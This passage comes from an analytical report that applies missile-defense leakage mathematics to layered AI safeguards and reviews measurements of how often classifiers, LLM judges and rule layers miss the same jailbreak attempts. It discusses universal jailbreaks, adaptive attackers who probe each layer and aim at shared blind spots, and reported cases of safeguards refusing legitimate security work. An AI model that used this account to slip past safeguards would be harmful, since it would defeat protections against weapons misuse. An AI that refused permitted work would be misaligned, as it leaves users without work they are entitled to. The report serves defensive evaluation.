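# How much protection layered AI safeguards give against attackers who keep trying: an analysis with the mathematics of missile defense

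## What do missile defense and AI safeguards have in common?

AI companies use safeguards to try to stop people from doing serious harm with their models. Xander Davies, who leads the safeguards team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, defined safeguards in the talk *Safeguards in 2025+* as technical controls that model providers put in place to reduce risk. No single safeguard works every time, so companies put several in a row, and a harmful request has to get past all of them. This approach is called defense in depth, a term from military strategy.

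Missile defense, like layered AI safeguards, uses more than one barrier because any one can fail. A country under attack fires interceptors at each incoming warhead at more than one point along its path. Analysts have long calculated how many warheads get through such a defense, and their methods suit any series of imperfect barriers that faces many attacks.

A few terms apply to both fields. A layer is one barrier in the series, and the stack is all the layers together. Leakage is the share of attacks that get through. L1, L2 and so on are the leakage of the individual layers, q is the leakage of the whole stack, and N is the number of attempts.

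### The path of a harmful request

The developer of a commercial chatbot would prefer a model with no knowledge of chemical weapons. But methods for deleting dangerous knowledge from a trained model leave some of it behind and make the model worse at other things, according to *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, a July 2025 explainer from the US policy group ARI. So the developer leaves the knowledge in and adds safeguards to keep users from getting it.

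The request first goes to a filter called a classifier, a model that classifies text as harmful or harmless. If the classifier flags the request, the user gets a refusal and the main model never processes the text. Otherwise the request goes to the main model, which the developer has trained to refuse such requests. An input that gets the model to help anyway is a jailbreak. Training cannot rule out jailbreaks, as ARI explains, because the model learns from a finite set of examples to draw a statistical boundary between what to answer and what to refuse, and attackers search for inputs that fall on the wrong side of it.

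If the model starts to answer, another classifier checks the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. Its classifier reads the request and the answer together while the model is still writing, and can stop the answer partway. Running a capable classifier over every conversation takes a lot of computation, so a probe, which needs less, screens the traffic first. The probe is a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity. In a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or one request in 2,000.

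In the last layer, human reviewers and specialized models search past conversations for jailbreaks, and the company can close the accounts behind them. Some companies also restrict who gets access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists user verification and tiered access among its members' options. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that a developer may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms and access tiers, and recommends that developers report on each separately.

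### The path of a warhead

*A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) divides the defense's job into steps, any of which can fail. Radars and infrared sensors have to detect the warhead and track it precisely enough to aim at. The defense then has to distinguish the warhead from any decoys traveling with it, which are objects that look like warheads to the sensors. The defender sets a threshold for how much an object must look like a warhead before the defense fires at it. A low threshold means firing at many decoys, while a high one means mistaking some real warheads for decoys and letting them through without a shot, which Wilkening calls "a free ride".

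If the defense classifies the warhead correctly, it fires. The single-shot kill probability is the chance that one interceptor destroys the warhead it is fired at. Designers in the late 1990s expected values of 0.80 to 0.85. They already had reason for caution, because the American Patriot system apparently achieved only 0.09 to 0.25, possibly less, in the 1991 Gulf War. This was partly because badly built Iraqi missiles shed fragments and swerved by accident.

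The upper tier of a missile defense engages warheads at high altitude. A warhead that survives comes down into the range of a lower tier, which has its own sensors and interceptors. US forces still use long-range interceptors first, then medium-range ones, then short-range defenses as a last resort, according to *America Needs an Air and Missile Defense Revolution*, a report from the defense think tank CSBA.

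Some failures defeat every interceptor at once. If the radar never finds a warhead, or the defense mistakes it for a decoy, extra interceptors don't help. Wilkening calls this a common-mode failure, and AI safeguards have a close equivalent. In Anthropic's system, a conversation reaches the larger classifier only if the probe flags it, so improving that classifier doesn't help with attacks the probe misses.

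### Where the comparison holds

| Missile defense | AI safeguards | Match | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead | One attempt at a harmful request | Loose | Each either gets through or does not, but the attacker can repeat a failed attempt at once |
| Interceptor layer | Safeguard | Close | The attack has to get past every layer |
| Leakage | Leakage | Close | Both are the share of attacks that get through |
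| Common-mode failure | Blind spot that several safeguards share | Close | One cause defeats several defenses together |
| Decoy | Harmless request that looks harmful | Loose | Both blur the line the defender must draw, but ordinary users send the look-alikes |
| Salvo | Automated querying | Loose | Interceptors run out, while a filter can go on checking requests; human reviewers can still fall behind |

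The first row omits a difference that favors the AI defender. A warhead that gets through arrives at full strength, but an answer that gets through may be less useful, because the tricks that get past a filter often make the model perform worse. When Cunningham and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4 on a hard science test under two kinds of attack, its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and to 49% under the other. Since the size of the drop depends on the attack, an attacker who keeps looking may find a method that weakens the model less.

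The comparison needs the most care with decoys. In missile defense, the attacker builds and pays for them. In AI, they are honest customers' requests that look like attacks, and the attacker pays nothing for them. This happens most in computer security, where defending a system and attacking it require much of the same knowledge. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Anthropic's coding assistant to look for security problems in the engineer's own product. The assistant found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) makes the same complaint on behalf of professional security teams, who lose time during live incidents.

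A false refusal, in which a filter blocks a harmless request, wastes a customer's time much as firing at a decoy wastes an interceptor. Enough false refusals will drive customers away, which limits how strict a developer can make a filter. An earlier version of Anthropic's system refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23% to computing costs, and Cunningham and colleagues write that these figures limited its use. Testers have begun to score models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, as the index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) does.

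### Three differences to keep in mind

A missile costs far more than a prompt, and attackers have far fewer of them. Wilkening estimated that regional arsenals held 50 to 200 missiles, and that a country could launch at most about a quarter of its missiles in a day because it would have too few mobile launchers. The people Anthropic recruited to attack its newest system made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, which is nearly two a minute and about a thousand times the number of missiles in the largest of those arsenals. A leakage rate that would be excellent against 200 missiles can therefore be poor against 198,000 prompts.

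Someone attacking an AI system also sees each refusal within seconds and can reword the request. Missile designers learn too, but more slowly. By Wilkening's account, the United States and Britain took years to develop countermeasures they trusted against the fairly simple radars around Moscow. An AI attacker may even be able to tell which layer refused, since Artificial Analysis was able to count refusals by the model separately from refusals by the interface in front of it. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) argues that an intelligent opponent can probe every layer and aim at the weakest point of each, so many weak layers together may add very little protection. In the sections that follow, a persistent attacker is someone who can retry easily and learn from each refusal.

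Finally, a successful prompt can be copied, whereas each new missile has to get through the defense again. Anyone who has the text of a jailbreak may be able to reuse it, without paying to find one, until the developer notices and closes the gap. The most valuable kind is the universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a domain; UNU's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* compares it to a master key. The research group FAR.AI reports in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that its toolkit found universal jailbreaks for two leading models at a cost of about $58 and $278, though it found none for two others.

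### "No leaks" and "few leaks"

How much leakage a defender can accept depends on what gets through. Wilkening lists three possible goals for a missile defense: blocking an attack completely, reducing it by some percentage, or ensuring that a given share of the defended targets survives. The model uses the first and strictest goal because the debate at the time was about nuclear, biological and chemical warheads.

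The choice of goal matters a great deal because a defense can meet a high standard and still often let a warhead through. The official American requirement in the 1990s was 95% confidence of destroying 95% of an attack, which allows one of 20 incoming warheads to land. Wilkening calculated that a defense that just met this requirement would stop all 20 only about two times in three.

AI developers face both kinds of problem at once. They worry most about misuse that helps people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the Frontier Model Forum describes an emerging consensus on these domains. According to ARI, a single success here could cause mass harm, so the sensible goal is "no leaks". Most other misuse is milder. The harm from spam and abusive messages is proportional to their number, so a safeguard that stops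 most of them prevents most of the harm, and "few leaks" is enough.

The same stack can succeed at one goal and fail at the other. If a stack lets through one harmful attempt in a hundred (q = 0.01), about 100 of 10,000 requests for spam get through, and the developer has prevented 99% of the harm. But if someone makes 100 attempts to get help with a weapon, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, assuming for simplicity that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the rest. For an even chance of stopping all 100, the developer would need to cut leakage to about 0.7%. For a 95% chance, it would need about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

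Current models are some way from that. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attack attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, the rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are for purpose-built jailbreaks, many of them from public attack competitions, and a less skilled attacker would succeed less often.

"No leaks" is still a somewhat harsh standard for AI, because building a weapon takes materials, skill and a series of correct answers. Anthropic's testers accordingly count a jailbreak as fully successful only if it produces detailed answers to eight different questions. The industry is also starting to sort leaks by how much they matter. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports on a Frontier Model Forum proposal to grade each jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope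 and how easy it is to use, much as the software industry grades security flaws. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons would rank near the top of such a scale, and the "no leaks" standard makes sense for leaks of that kind.

### Has anyone made this comparison before?

No one appears to have compared AI safeguards with missile defense using numbers. Writers on AI safety borrow the idea of layers from other fields. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) takes it from nuclear reactor safety and computer security. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) also draws on nuclear safety, and describes each layer as a barrier with holes. OscarD starts from military strategy, with the example of defending a capital city, but calculates nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody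 says what a layer is worth", and then multiplies the miss rates of four layers without referring to missiles.

The closest mathematics comes from computer security. Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, worked out how the chance of a breach depends on the number and quality of defenses and the number of attackers. Lohn knew of no earlier simple treatment, but Wilkening had published the same rule for multiplying layers twenty years before, in a journal that computer security researchers had little reason to read. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, extended the model to very large numbers of attempts and to attackers who learn from their failures, which brings it close to the problem of jailbreaks. But the paper is about defending computer networks and does not use missile defense.

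The calculations that join the two fields in the following sections are therefore original to this report. The formulas and the measurements of AI safeguards come from published work, but no earlier author has checked whether the formulas fit the measurements.

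## How is leakage through several layers calculated, and what do shared weaknesses do to it?

### One warhead, then many

Wilkening's model starts with one interceptor and one warhead. If the interceptor's single-shot kill probability is k, it misses with probability 1 − k. A defense that fires n interceptors at the warhead fails only if all n miss. If the shots are independent, so that one miss makes the next neither more nor less likely, this happens with probability (1 − k)ⁿ. The chance of a kill is therefore:

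1 − (1 − k)ⁿ

With k = 0.8, the warhead has a 20% chance of surviving one shot, a 4% chance of surviving two and a 0.8% chance of surviving three. Each extra shot cuts the leakage to a fifth, so a defender who can't build a better interceptor can apparently compensate by firing more.

Let K be the chance that the defense destroys a given warhead, counting every shot fired at it. If K is the same for every warhead and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all W warheads is Kᵂ, which falls quickly as W grows. Two shots at k = 0.8 give K = 0.96, but against 20 warheads the chance of stopping them all is 0.96²⁰, or 44%. A third shot at each warhead raises it to 85%. The same formula works for prompts, with 1 − q in place of K and N in place of W, as long as the attempts are independent, which they may not be when someone keeps rewording one request.

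Wilkening also gives several reasons why shots at the same warhead may not be independent. A failed shot can knock the warhead off course or change how it looks to the sensors, which makes the next shot easier or harder. A radar guiding many interceptors at once may guide each of them less well. Multiplication still gives the right answer, but only if the second shot's kill probability is its chance of success against warheads that the first shot missed. Likewise, the right leakage for an AI developer's second layer is its leakage against attacks that got past the first. A developer can easily use the layer's leakage against all attacks by mistake, because an ordinary test of the layer produces that figure.

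### Several layers

If a defense has m layers that fail independently, the leakage of the whole stack is the product of the leakages of the layers:

q = L1 × L2 × … × Lm

In Wilkening's example, each of two layers destroys 97% of the warheads that reach it. Each leaks 3%, so together they leak 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09%. The chance of stopping all of 100 warheads is then 0.9991¹⁰⁰, or about 0.9. A single 97% layer would stop all 100 less than one time in twenty.

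An AI system might have three layers of safeguards: a filter on requests, the model's trained refusals, and a filter on answers. Suppose each layer lets through 10% of the harmful attempts that reach it, a figure chosen for illustration, not measured. Of 1,000 attempts, 100 get past the request filter, the model answers 10 of those, and the answer filter lets 1 through. So q is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, and these three mediocre layers do nearly as well as two very good layers of missile defense.

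Layering can also make up for weaker interceptors. *Layered Defenses and Interceptor Efficiency*, published by 38 North, a website that covers North Korea, analyzes an attack of 50 missiles on South Korea. For a 90% chance that nothing gets through, a single layer that fires two shots at each missile needs interceptors with a kill probability of 0.954. Adding a second layer that also fires two shots lowers this to 0.786, just under the 0.8 that the analysis treats as feasible based on tests.

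In this formula, though, two layers that fire two shots each are the same as one layer that fires four, because neither altitude nor the radar guiding the interceptor affects the result. A second layer helps in practice by making independence more believable, since a different interceptor with its own radar is less likely to fail for the same reason as the first. Wilkening therefore specifies separate sensors for each layer, and cautions that there are few ways to test the independence assumption under wartime conditions. *Simple ballistic-missile-defense model to help decision makers*, an earlier model from Los Alamos National Laboratory, defines a layered defense as a succession of independent systems.

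Some safeguards that look like two layers work as one. Anthropic's larger classifier checks only what the probe has flagged, so an attack escapes if either of them misses it. If each missed 10% of the attacks it checked, the pair would stop 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and leak 19%. Two independent layers with the same miss rate would leak only 1% if an attack had to get past both. The real miss rates may be far below 10%, but the probe and the classifier still count as a single layer in any calculation that multiplies leakage rates.

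### Failures that defeat every shot

Missile defense has the same problem, because an interceptor can hit only what the radar has found. Wilkening uses P(track) for the chance that no common-mode failure occurs, whether in detecting, tracking or classifying the warhead or in passing the data to the interceptors. The chance of destroying a warhead becomes:

K = P(track) × [1 − (1 − k)ⁿ]

More shots push the part in brackets toward 1, but K can never exceed P(track).

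For an 80% chance of stopping all 10 warheads in an attack, K¹⁰ has to be at least 0.8, so K has to be at least 0.978. P(track) has to be higher than 0.978, since it is a ceiling on K. With interceptors that have a kill probability of 0.7, the defense needs four shots at each warhead if P(track) is 0.99, and six if it is 0.98. If it is 0.97, no number of shots is enough. Even six shots would be hard to manage. Wilkening considers four a reasonable upper limit because the command system has to track every interceptor in flight, and one interceptor's seeker may mistake another for the target.

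The ceiling matters more as the number of warheads grows. With P(track) at 0.99, which is very good by 1990s standards, the defense can meet the 80% goal against 22 warheads but not 23, even with perfect interceptors.

A single cause can also defeat layers that have separate sensors and interceptors. If something defeats both of the 0.97 layers for 1% of warheads, the chance of stopping all 100 falls from 91% to 33%. At 0.1%, it falls to 83%. Wilkening's main example, a two-layer defense meant to have an even chance of stopping 100 warheads, holds only if common-mode errors between the layers stay below about 0.1%. Demonstrating a rate that low would take thousands of trials, and no missile defense has had anywhere near that many.

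The AI example is just as sensitive. Suppose that 1% of attempts exploit a weakness that all three layers share, perhaps a way of phrasing a request that none of their training data covered. Those attempts always get through. The other 99% face three independent layers, as before, so the leakage is:

q = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 1.1%

A weakness that affects one attempt in a hundred has made the stack leak eleven times as much. Each layer now misses 10.9% of attempts instead of 10%, a difference too small to detect in a test with a few hundred attacks. The developer could test every layer separately and find nothing wrong, then multiply the results and report a leakage of about 0.13%.

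Improving each layer separately does little to reduce q while the shared weakness remains. If the developer cut each layer's own leakage from 10% to 1%, the independent part of q would fall from one in a thousand to one in a million, but q itself would fall only from 1.1% to 1.0%. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would help about as little, but halving the shared weakness would reduce q to 0.6%.

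### When the overlap is partial

A common-mode failure defeats every layer completely. More often, two layers only tend to miss the same attacks, and the failure correlation φ measures the strength of this tendency.

To calculate it, give each attack a score of 1 if a layer misses it and 0 if the layer catches it. The average score is the layer's leakage, L, and the standard deviation is √(L(1 − L)). φ is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the scores of two layers. It equals the joint miss rate, minus the L1L2 that independence would give, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Rearranging gives the leakage of the pair:

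joint leakage = L1L2 + φ√(L1(1 − L1)L2(1 − L2))

The first term is the product rule, and the second is the extra leakage from shared weaknesses. For two layers that each leak 10%, the product is 1% and the square root is 9%. With φ = 0.5, the pair leaks 1% + 4.5%, or 5.5%. The second layer stops 90% of attacks overall, but only 45% of those that get past the first.

| Failure correlation (φ) | Two layers that each leak 10% | Two layers that each leak 1% |
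|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.31% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

Even a small correlation can greatly increase leakage. A φ of 0.1, which many researchers would consider weak, nearly doubles the joint leakage of the 10% layers and multiplies that of the 1% layers by eleven. The better the layers are, the larger the factor by which the product rule understates their joint leakage. At φ = 0.5, that factor is 5.5 for the weaker pair and about 50 for the stronger one. The second layer still reduces leakage in every row but the last, though by much less than the product rule implies.

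The correlation φ between two layers can look moderate even when their weaknesses overlap completely, because it can only reach 1 if both layers have the same leakage. Suppose one layer leaks 10% and the other 1%. The overlap is greatest when the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses. The weaker layer then adds no protection, yet φ is only 0.30.

φ describes pairs of layers, so it doesn't determine how often three layers all miss the same attempt. In the running example, suppose every pair has φ = 0.5, so both layers in any pair miss 5.5% of attempts. All three layers together could then miss anywhere from 1% to 5.5%, depending on how the misses overlap. Even the low end is far above the 0.1% that independence gives. The only way to know the leakage of a whole stack is to run attacks against all of it and count what gets through.

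### Why separately built defenses fail together

Layers built by different teams, using different methods, may not fail independently. Software engineers tested this kind of independence in the 1980s. For critical systems such as aircraft controls, some of them proposed having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each answer. They reasoned that teams that never talked to each other would make different mistakes.

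Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed that this doesn't follow. The reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a newly written version fails on a particular input. Two versions written separately both fail on that input with probability θ². To get the overall rate of joint failure, we average θ² over all inputs, and the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance:

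chance that both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both versions fail if their failures are independent overall. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so two versions can fail independently on each input and still fail together more often overall than the first term alone would give.

Suppose that in the AI example, nine attacks in ten are easy to catch and each layer misses 5% of them, while the tenth is hard and each layer misses 55% of those. Each layer's leakage is still 10% on average, and the layers are independent within each group. But two layers now jointly miss 3.3% of attacks instead of 1%, and all three miss 1.7% instead of 0.1%. Nearly all of the leaks come from the hard tenth, and leakage rises even though the layers share no bugs and none was copied from another.

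Eckhardt and Lee's average also assumes that inputs arrive in a fixed mix, as they roughly do in an aircraft, but an attacker chooses the inputs. If the attacker learns which attacks are hard to stop and sends only those, the same three layers let through 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 17%, of them. The leakage rate of an AI stack therefore depends on the mix of attacks, and a better attacker will choose a mix that leaks more.

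Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, give a more hopeful form of the theory, in which the two versions come from different development methods, so an input can be hard for one method and easy for the other. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which measures how far the same inputs are hard for both and can be negative. In the AI example, if the hard tenth of attacks for one layer doesn't overlap with the hard tenth for another, the two layers jointly miss 0.75% of attacks, fewer than the 1% they would miss if their failures were independent.

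So whether two layers are weak against different attacks matters more than whether different people built them. A request filter and an answer filter trained on the same examples of harmful text probably share more weaknesses than a text filter and a review of an account's behavior over a month. These are guesses that only measurements of real AI safeguards can settle.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, ran the best-known test. The program was for a simple antimissile system and had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification, under instructions not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated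 inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

Six versions never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and as many as eight failed together on a few. Based on the versions' individual failure rates, joint failures would have occurred on about 126 inputs if the versions had failed independently, a tenth of the actual number. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with high statistical confidence.

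The programmers were students who all worked from one specification, so the factor of ten may not apply elsewhere. The inputs were also random, and no one was looking for weak spots. But the experiment does show that working separately isn't enough to make people's mistakes independent, so anyone who claims that a set of defenses is independent should have to show it.

### The "97 percent" interceptor

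In October 2017, President Trump said on television that an American missile could knock out an incoming missile 97 percent of the time, and that two were sure to do it. The claim could only have applied to Ground-based Midcourse Defense, which has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to protect the United States from long-range missiles. Panda and Narang (2017) worked out in *Deadly Overconfidence* where the 97 percent figure probably came from.

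The interceptors had hit their targets in 10 of 18 tests, or 56%, and the military planned to fire four at each incoming missile. With k = 0.56 and n = 4, the formula gives 1 − 0.44⁴, or 96%. If k is 0.57, it gives 97%. Panda and Narang concluded that someone had told the president the chance for four interceptors and he had mistaken it for the chance for one. Two interceptors at 56% each would stop a missile 81% of the time. If 11 missiles were launched, enough to use up all 44 interceptors, there would be about a one in three chance of at least one warhead getting through.

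The official record has improved slightly since then. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* listed 10 intercepts in 18 attempts in its 2018 edition and 12 in 19 in its 2021 edition. The 2021 edition also lists eight failures, which would bring the total to 20 attempts, but the agency seems to have counted a 2019 test that fired two interceptors as one attempt with two intercepts. Another success followed in December 2023, which American Machinist's *Boeing, Raytheon Report Successful Missile Intercept* (2023) called the program's 13th. That makes 13 in 20 by the agency's method, or 12 in 20 if each test counts once.

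The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) counts only 11 successes in the same 20 tests. The difference is probably a 2006 test in which the interceptor grazed the target without destroying it. Grego's *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* (2014) reports that the Pentagon's head of testing scored it "a hit, but not a kill".

The 97 percent claim hardly depends on which count is right. Four shots, each with a 55% chance of a kill, give a combined chance of 96%. Four at 60% give 97%, and four at 65% give 98.5%. The formula therefore supports a figure close to the president's, if that figure refers to four interceptors and the shots are independent.

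The test history gives good reason to doubt that interceptors fail independently. Grego describes two faults that were common to many of them. In one, thruster vibrations upset the guidance system of the kill vehicle, the part that collides with the warhead. In the other, a battery problem affected every interceptor in the fleet, and the agency said it would fix them all. Interceptors that share a guidance fault can fail for the same reason, so firing four of them does not give four independent chances of a hit.

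The guidance fault also shows how long a shared weakness can stay hidden. A test in January 2010 failed before the fault could appear, because someone at the factory had left out a small part called a lockwire. The agency found the fault only when it repeated the test in December. Finding it and repairing the interceptors already in their silos cost nearly $2 billion, according to Scientific American's *We Can’t Count on Missile Defense to Defeat Incoming Nukes*.

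If a shared fault disables all four interceptors 10% of the time, and the overall kill probability for a single shot stays at 56%, the chance of a kill falls from 96% to 88%. If the shared fault occurs 20% of the time, the chance is 79%. If all failures are shared, it is 56%, and the last three interceptors add nothing. We can't tell from the test record which of these cases is closest to the truth, because all but one of the tests fired a single interceptor. Such tests measure k, but not how often several interceptors fail together.

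Even the kill probability, k, is uncertain, because 11 successes in 20 tests give it a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 74%. Across that range, the chance that at least one of four independent shots succeeds goes from 81% to more than 99%. Grego (2017), in *No, Missile Defense Will Not Work 97% of the Time*, used a kill probability of 40 to 50% and found a 28 to 50% chance that at least one of five missiles would get through. She called this estimate a best case, partly because it assumed that failures were uncorrelated.

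The tests were also easier than a real attack would be. The American Physical Society says that in every successful test, the planners chose a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. None of the tests used more than one attacking missile. The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, is more positive. Its fiscal 2025 assessment, in *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, is that the system has shown it can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. But the office also wants a simulation of the whole missile defense system, and says no one can fully assess the system's effectiveness without one. The Missile Defense Agency stopped funding that simulation in fiscal 2024.

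Layered defense has a better record at shorter ranges. Lieutenant General Collins (2026), director of the Missile Defense Agency, told Congress that American and Israeli systems working together had defeated several large Iranian missile attacks and saved thousands of lives. THAAD, the upper layer in 38 North's example, made 16 intercepts in 16 attempts between the start of its current test program in 2006 and August 2021, according to the agency. These systems face slower missiles and have had far more use in combat. Several layers can do a great deal of good without being fully independent. But Collins doesn't say how many missiles each layer missed, so we can't tell from this record how close to independent the layers were.

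### How wrong the inputs can be

Leakage estimates can be wrong not only because of correlation but also because the numbers that go into the formula are badly off, as they were for Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War. Claims made shortly after the war put its success rate against Iraqi Scud missiles at 96%. According to Wilkening, after critics challenged that figure, the Army lowered its claim to 40% of the missiles aimed at Israel and 70% of those fired at Saudi Arabia. The Army had high confidence in only 25% of cases that the warhead was destroyed. Congress's investigators at the General Accounting Office found evidence for only 9%, and thought the true figure might be lower.

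Part of the gap comes from the definition of success. The Army counted an intercept as successful if it damaged the warhead or knocked it far enough off course to spare the target. That standard is reasonable for a conventional warhead aimed at an airfield, but much less so for a nuclear warhead over a city. Evaluators of AI safeguards must make a similar choice when they decide how detailed and accurate a harmful answer must be to count as a leak.

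If a defense fires two interceptors at each missile and their failures are independent, the first claim of a 96% success rate per interceptor implies that it stops 99.8% of missiles. With a success rate of 25% it stops 44%, and with 9% it stops 17%. Correcting for correlation between the failures could not fix a calculation that started with 96%.

Errors in the estimated leak rates also multiply from layer to layer. If each of the three AI layers leaks 20% instead of 10%, perhaps because the testers were less skilled than the real attackers, then even with independent layers the stack leaks 0.8% instead of 0.1%, which is eight times as much.

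## Do AI safeguards fail on the same attacks?

AI safeguards often fail on the same attacks, according to several measurements from 2026. Two AI models that each judge whether something is dangerous miss many of the same attacks, even when different companies built them. Safeguards that work in very different ways share fewer misses, and in one case their misses were nearly independent. Most of these tests used older models or attackers who didn't adapt, so they are better evidence about which kinds of safeguard miss the same attacks than about how often attacks get through a current commercial stack.

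### Two judges, or a judge and a list of rules

An AI agent is a model that can act on a computer, for example by running commands or deleting files. A company can check each action before it runs, using either fixed rules or a judge, a second AI model that decides whether to allow the action. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested both on 1,119 actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. The rule layer was a list of 174 text patterns. The judges were four general-purpose chat models, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

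The rule layer missed 13.4% of the 560 dangerous actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, they would have missed about 8 of the same actions, and they missed 7. A second judge also missed 10.5%. If the two judges' misses were independent, they would have missed about 6 of the same actions, but they missed 29. Of the 59 dangerous actions that got past the first judge, the rule layer caught 52 and the second judge caught 30.

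Yang converts such counts into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. If n independent layers each miss a share g of attacks, together they miss gⁿ. Setting gⁿ equal to the measured joint miss rate and solving for n gives:

multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean miss rate)

For two layers, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their miss rates. The two judges have a joint miss rate of 29/560, or 5.2%, and a geometric mean of 10.5%. The formula divides the natural logarithms of these rates, −2.96 / −2.25, which gives about 1.3, so the two judges protect about as well as 1.3 independent ones. For the rule layer and the judge, the formula gives 2.06. A value above 2 would mean that they miss the same attacks less often than expected by chance, but there were only 7 joint misses, and the 95% interval of 1.72 to 2.48 includes values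 below 2.

This number can be misleading when one layer is much better than the other. In the earlier example, the layer that leaks 10% misses everything that the 1% layer misses, so it adds nothing, yet the formula gives 1.33. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value next to each result. That value is 1.00 for the pair of judges and 1.06 for the rule layer paired with the judge, so this problem doesn't explain the difference between the two pairs' results.

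The pattern held for the other judges. Some of them sometimes asked for human review instead of deciding, and Yang also ran a stricter count that treats these requests as misses. On that count, every pair of judges was worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and all four judges together were worth 1.65. Every pairing of the rules with a judge was worth 1.9 to 2.1.

Using judges from different companies didn't help much. When Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, pairing it with any of the other four gave 1.26 to 1.34 layers on the strict count, about the same as two judges from one company. Using two different models still seems better than asking the same one twice. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), AI reviewers looked for 150 known errors. Two reviews by one model found 43%, and one review each by two models found 57%. Two independent reviewers would have found 64%.

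Improving a layer also doesn't always improve the stack. When Yang added a set of cloud-computing rules to the rule layer, that layer's miss rate fell by a fifth. But stacks with three judges caught no more attacks than before, because they had already stopped every attack the new rules caught.

Rules and judges may not fail so independently elsewhere. The developers had tuned the rules on 300 of the actions and patched them after seeing another 630. On the remaining 189, which came from areas the rules weren't written for, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous ones. Even if it fails independently, a layer that weak lets through about half of what its partner misses. Yang also ran the checks on risky code snippets collected by another team. Every layer missed most of them, and the misses of paired rules and judges were only about midway between full overlap and independence.

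Most importantly, nobody in Yang's tests was trying to get past the checks. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and then only the judge can stop it.

### Chatbot filters against fixed attacks

Stacks that protect chatbots show a similar pattern. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested single safeguards and combinations against five known jailbreak methods on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. They report how much each safeguard reduced attack success compared with the unprotected model. The share of attack success that remains is the safeguard's leakage, so we can multiply the leakages of the individual safeguards and compare the product with the combination's leakage. The comparison is rough because the figures are averages over the five methods and the attacker had several tries at each request.

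| Combination | Leakage if the parts were independent | Measured leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Three filters on requests | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Three filters on answers | 3.2% | 13.3% |
| A pair of request filters, then a pair of answer filters | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| A pair of request filters, a step that modifies the request, then three answer filters | 1.9% | 2.6% |

In the last two rows, the parts are whole stages, so the prediction already includes any overlap within a stage.

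Compared with the prediction for filters that fail independently, the three answer filters leaked about four times as much and the three request filters about twice as much. The answer filters were all guard models, language models trained to recognize harmful content, and were about the same size. The request filters ranged from 86 million to 20 billion parameters, so they may have had less in common. Leakage across stages was closer to the prediction than leakage within the answer stage.

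Even with this overlap, the largest stack stopped 97% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. It stopped 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two newer small models. But Luo and Han had picked the five attack methods because they worked against unprotected models, and no one adapted them to the safeguards.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested an attacker that does adapt. They built a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna, an open model from 2023 that is fairly easy to jailbreak. The attacker was an automated search that was given the identity of the safeguard it faced and kept revising its attempts. The targets were 100 harmful behaviors, each a request for a particular kind of harmful help. They repeated every search three times from different random starts, and repeated the whole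 experiment on Llama 2, also from 2023, which refuses more readily.

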